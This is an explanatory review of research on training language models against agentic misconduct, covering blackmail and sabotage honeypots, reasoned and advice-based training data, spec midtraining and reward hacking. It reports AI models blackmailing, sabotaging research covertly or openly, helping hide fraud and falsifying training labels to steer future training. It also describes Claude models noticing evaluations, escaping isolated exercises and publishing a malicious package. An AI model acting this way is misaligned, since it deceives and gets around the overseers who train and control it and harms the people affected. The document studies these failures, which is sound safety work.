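In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the blackmail. Anthropic's alignment training might have accidentally rewarded such behavior. The behavior might have spread from other training, such as the tasks that build a model's capabilities. Or the alignment training might have left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. On this account, Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might.

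In a related scenario, where the agent could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when it was called Claude than when it had a randomly chosen name, though the rate was still quite high with the name Claude. Alignment training seems to have shaped the character called Claude more than other characters the model could play. This is good evidence that the training was narrow, but it doesn't show that the lack of agent data made it narrow, because the name changed while the agent format stayed the same.

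Anthropic also ran a scaled-down version of its alignment training on a smaller model. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, misconduct fell only slightly and leveled off early. This counts against the first explanation, since training that rewarded misconduct should have increased it. It also suggests that more of the same data wouldn't have solved the problem.

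The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that models kept improving during reinforcement learning, but the runs they describe used environments aimed at harmlessness, so those runs can't show whether training on coding or other capabilities had encouraged the misconduct. The success of the remedies doesn't rule out this explanation either, because good examples might suppress misconduct whatever its cause.

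Outside work supports the idea that models learn from text how an AI is expected to behave. *Alignment Pretraining*, which OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) summarizes, found that training on synthetic documents about misaligned AI made models behave worse.

### Near-test scenarios, with and without reasons

As a remedy, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on situations like those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. Average misconduct on three honeypots (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) fell from 22% to 15%. The drop was surprisingly small given that the training examples closely matched the test and always showed the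 right action.

The researchers then generated new answers with extra instructions in the system prompt, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They removed these instructions before training, so the model had to learn to answer that way without them. In one of the new transcripts, the assistant objected that altering performance data would falsify records, and planned to challenge an unfair comparison through proper channels. Training on answers from the best set of instructions cut misconduct to about 3%.

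Kutasov and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasons for good behavior works better than only demonstrating it. They had turned off the model's separate thinking, so the reasons were part of the visible answer. However, the added instructions also encouraged openness and deference to humans, so the improved answers may have differed in more than their reasoning.

### Advice on other people's dilemmas

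Their most efficient dataset, called "difficult advice", moved the dilemma from the AI to the user. In these chats, the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude advised them. In one example, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wanted to let automated defenses act on more of the network without human approval. An earlier automated response had cut off power to 47,000 customers, but attackers were now exploiting the approval delay. Claude declined to choose a threshold by itself, and suggested automatic responses for small, reversible actions and human approval for riskier ones.

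The table shows average misconduct on the three honeypots after further training of Claude Sonnet 4:

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-test scenarios, good behavior only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-test scenarios, answers with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| Larger set of near-test scenarios with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Difficult advice, answers not rewritten | Not given | 19% |
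| Difficult advice, complete process | 3 million | About 1% |

The last figure follows from Kutasov and colleagues' statement that rewriting the answers reduced misconduct 19-fold. They say in their introduction that the advice data reduced misconduct to zero.

To make the dataset, Claude wrote a scenario based on part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. It drafted and improved the user's message, then answered it with the constitution's principles in mind. It then reviewed the whole exchange against the relevant section and rewrote the answer. When the step of improving the user's message was skipped, misconduct rose only to 2%, within the margin of error. Without the final rewrite, the rate was 19%, barely better than with no further training. Nearly all of the benefit therefore depended on the quality of the answers.

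Sonnet 4 also had the best overall score on a broader automated audit of Claude's behavior after training on the 3 million tokens of advice, ahead of versions trained on 30 million or 85 million tokens of near-test scenarios. Production models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on near-test scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Those two models also differed in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence about the effect of the training data than the Sonnet 4 audit does.

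The advice data was closer to the test in content than in format. Before choosing principles for the scenarios, Claude received a summary of the problem Anthropic wanted to fix, which was a model willing to take extreme action to advance its own interests. The power-grid example also concerns how much an automated system should do without human approval. These results show that lessons about oversight can carry over from chat to agents, but they don't show that any thoughtful chat data makes agents safe.

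### Documents and stories about AI

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change what the model expected of AI in general. They used *synthetic document fine-tuning*, which trains a model on generated texts that resemble its pretraining data, such as articles, blog posts and stories. These texts can describe a character and its motives at length, without the back-and-forth of a chat. They applied this training to a pretrained model, then fine-tuned it on ordinary chats so that it would act as an assistant.

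Some documents discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AI systems that behaved well, though none was specifically about blackmail. About 14 million tokens of stories were enough to reduce misconduct, and a larger mix of constitutional documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. This result isn't directly comparable with the 22% to 1% drop from the advice data, because the experiment used a different starting model and measured only blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories in which characters set healthy boundaries, dealt with self-criticism and stayed calm in hard conversations lowered misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind, ethical AI would have worked.

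Kutasov and colleagues compared documents with chats by turning each document into a chat in which a user asked about Claude's values and received the document's content as the answer. Models trained on the original documents learned the facts about the constitution better and produced fewer fabricated claims about it. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions, which depend more on behavior. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that models learn facts from documents in pretraining and learn how to use those facts from chats.

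The model didn't fully adopt the character it had read about. After this training, it still answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, as did Claude Opus 4.5. This fits the earlier finding that behavior depended on the AI's name.

The improvements also lasted through some further training. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train four versions of a smaller model on harmlessness, three of which had already been trained on constitutional documents. The versions that started out better stayed better. This was an easy test of whether the documents' effect would last, because the reinforcement learning pushed in the same direction as the documents.

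### Model Spec Midtraining

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on open models in *Model Spec Midtraining*. After pretraining, they trained the models on documents about a *model spec*, which describes how a model should behave, as Claude's constitution does. This stage is called *midtraining*. They then fine-tuned the models on chats that demonstrated the behavior.

The documents can affect what a model learns from the chats. In a simple experiment, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were trained on identical chats that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The chats fit both explanations, but the first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transportation, while the second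 favored pro-American political positions.

The researchers then wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals, and tested two Qwen models on honeypots based on Anthropic's email scenario. The chats used for fine-tuning had only one turn, while the test involved tools, a long context and an opportunity for misconduct that the agent had to discover. The average misconduct rates were:

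| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then chats | 5% | 7% |

The documents made the chats far more effective, but they weren't always necessary. When Li and colleagues increased the number of single-turn chats from 1,250 to as many as 80,000, Qwen3's misconduct as an agent fell nearly to zero even without the documents, as long as the chats included written reasoning. For that model, the documents mainly reduced the number of chats needed, by a factor of about ten.

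They also compared ways of writing the spec. Starting from five bare rules, they added either explanations of the rules or more detailed subrules, and both reduced misconduct. Explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify doing harm. In Qwen2.5, this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

### Independent tests of document training

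Other experiments have found these effects less reliable. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping business in which an AI assigns crews to voyages. They trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter for assigning crews fairly, then on 8,192 chat examples in which the charter's choice was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the chat examples with ones that favored profit over the charter reduced that to 13%.

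Both versions of the model could still recall the charter and endorsed it about equally in chat, so a developer who only asked about their values would have missed the change. The documents also did little for rules that the fine-tuning examples didn't demonstrate. Compliance with two such rules rose from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, while compliance with the demonstrated rules was nearly perfect. The task is simple and most results come from a single training run, but the experiment shows that a small amount of conflicting data can undo what a model learned from documents.

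OpenAI trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems that chose to behave well. After further training in reasoning, the model did no better on average in agent tests than models trained on documents about badly behaved AI or on no such documents. It did improve on a version of the blackmail scenario, the same kind of test on which Anthropic saw large gains. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so it didn't test the combination of documents and chats that had worked best for Li and colleagues.

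### Adding tools that the model doesn't need

To test the effect of context format more directly, Kutasov and colleagues trained the pretrained model behind Claude Sonnet 4 with reinforcement learning on several mixes of harmlessness chats. The original chats covered many subjects, but most had a harmful request or jailbreak in the user's message and little or no system prompt. For the new versions, the researchers kept the user's message and added longer, more varied system prompts and definitions of tools that were never useful for the request. In the bank letter example, the user would ask only for the text of the letter, and the context would include an email tool that the model didn't need.

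Honeypot scores improved faster when the mix included these altered chats. Kutasov and colleagues say in their introduction that this training "substantially reduced" misconduct, but in their results they describe "a small but significant improvement" in how fast the model improved. The second description is more precise, and they give no final misconduct rates to support the first.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the tool definitions and system prompts changed together. Some of the new prompts tried to describe a situation in which helping with the harmful request would be acceptable, so the model faced harder cases as well as new formats. Still, the change takes little work, because developers can reuse their existing requests and don't need to build working tools.

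### Missing formats or missing lessons

In Anthropic's experiments, improving the answers in chat data reduced misconduct more than adding agent formats did, which suggests that a lack of those formats was not the whole problem. Rewriting the answers in the advice chats lowered misconduct from 19% to about 1% without any change of format, whereas adding unused tools and new system prompts helped only a little. Training on scenarios close to the test, with the right format and the right actions, left misconduct at 15% until the answers included the reasons for those actions. The experiments used different training methods, so the sizes of these effects aren't strictly comparable.

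A plausible explanation is that the older chats lacked important content as well as agent formats. Training a model to refuse harmful requests teaches it what to do when a user wants something bad, but gives it little practice at deciding what to do when its own assigned goal conflicts with the wishes of the people in charge. This conflict rarely comes up in chat but can easily come up in agent work, so missing content could look like a failure to handle a new format. The advice data supplied the missing content through conversations about other people's choices.

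Two findings on refusal also suggest that content can carry over between formats. Huang and colleagues got more than half of their long-context gain from short examples, and Nawal and colleagues reduced harmful tool calls in some models with plain-text refusals. But Kutasov and colleagues' honeypots don't measure refusal, and an agent that has learned not to blackmail an executive might still email the fraudulent bank letter when a user asks it to. A fuller test would involve training on the original and rewritten answers, each with and without agent contexts, and measuring both unrequested misconduct and refusals of harmful tasks.

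### Misbehavior learned during tool use

Chat data did much less for models that had already learned to misbehave in agent tasks. *Reward hacking* means earning a high reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack on coding tasks became misaligned more broadly. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the models' misbehavior included cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety research.

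Later safety training on chats reportedly fixed the models' behavior in chat but not in agent tasks. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) says the fine-tuning fixes failed to generalize beyond "chat-like contexts". *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that more varied safety training did work, as did preventing the cheating or telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The success of more varied data is some of the best evidence that the range of contexts in safety training matters.

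*Conditional misalignment* also found that good chats didn't remove the misbehavior that code-like prompts triggered in GPT-4o after it was trained on insecure code. When the training mix was 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chats, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the system prompt told it to answer in a code template. Training on 10,000 good chats after the insecure code didn't remove the misbehavior either.

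How often reward hacking causes broad misalignment is less certain. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the Anthropic experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models learned to cheat fairly consistently, but their other misconduct varied widely. One small model framed a colleague for wrongdoing in 65% of runs but misbehaved in only 2.5% to 5.5% of cases on three other tests.

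Changing what a model believes about cheating may not stop it from becoming misaligned when it learns to cheat. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training tasks. The model came to describe reward hacking favorably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that hadn't read the documents. Including a similar message in the prompt while the model learned to cheat did prevent the misalignment.

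Chat data may have worked so much better against blackmail because that misconduct had a different source. If Kutasov and colleagues' diagnosis is right, Claude 4 had never learned how to act in such a situation, and training on examples of good advice taught it. A model rewarded for cheating with tools, however, has learned a competing behavior in contexts that chat data doesn't cover. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

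### Failures in newer Claude models

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail evaluation, according to Anthropic. For Haiku 4.5, this is weaker evidence than it seems because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios similar to the test. Models may also recognize the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being evaluated raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests can't rule out harmful behavior in other situations, that they experimented mainly on small and medium-sized models, and that the methods may work differently at other companies.

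Lynch and colleagues went looking for new failures in simulated agent work, and found four main kinds:

- **Covert sabotage.** Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly disabled an AI experiment it objected to in 11 of 20 runs. No Claude model hid such an action, but Claude Opus 4.6 interfered openly and without permission in 13 of 20.
- **Help with fraud.** A startup founder asked an agent to hide a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.
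- **False labels.** Claude models sometimes mislabeled another model's behavior to influence how future models would be trained.
- **Coaching a whistleblower.** After its own attempts to contact outsiders failed, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her write a post that raised doubts about a misleading safety claim.

The false labels provide the best controlled evidence. The researchers gave models transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. When told that an honest answer would train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the consequence was reversed, it did so 3.3% of the time. Stricter label definitions and an option to decline both reduced false labeling, but some Claude models still gave false labels when they could have declined.

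In several of these cases, Claude acted on a moral concern by going around the people in charge instead of openly refusing. Training that emphasizes ethical reasons could conceivably encourage this, but Lynch and colleagues had no version of Claude without such training to compare. They also searched for failures and chose the labeling transcripts to involve values that Claude tends to defend, so the results can't be used to rank Claude against other models or to estimate how common these failures are in ordinary use.

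More serious failures occurred outside simulations. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. In its reasoning, the model kept stating that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Anthropic's pre-release tests hadn't revealed misalignment this severe.

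In a simulated version of that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced such reasoning on a separate test.
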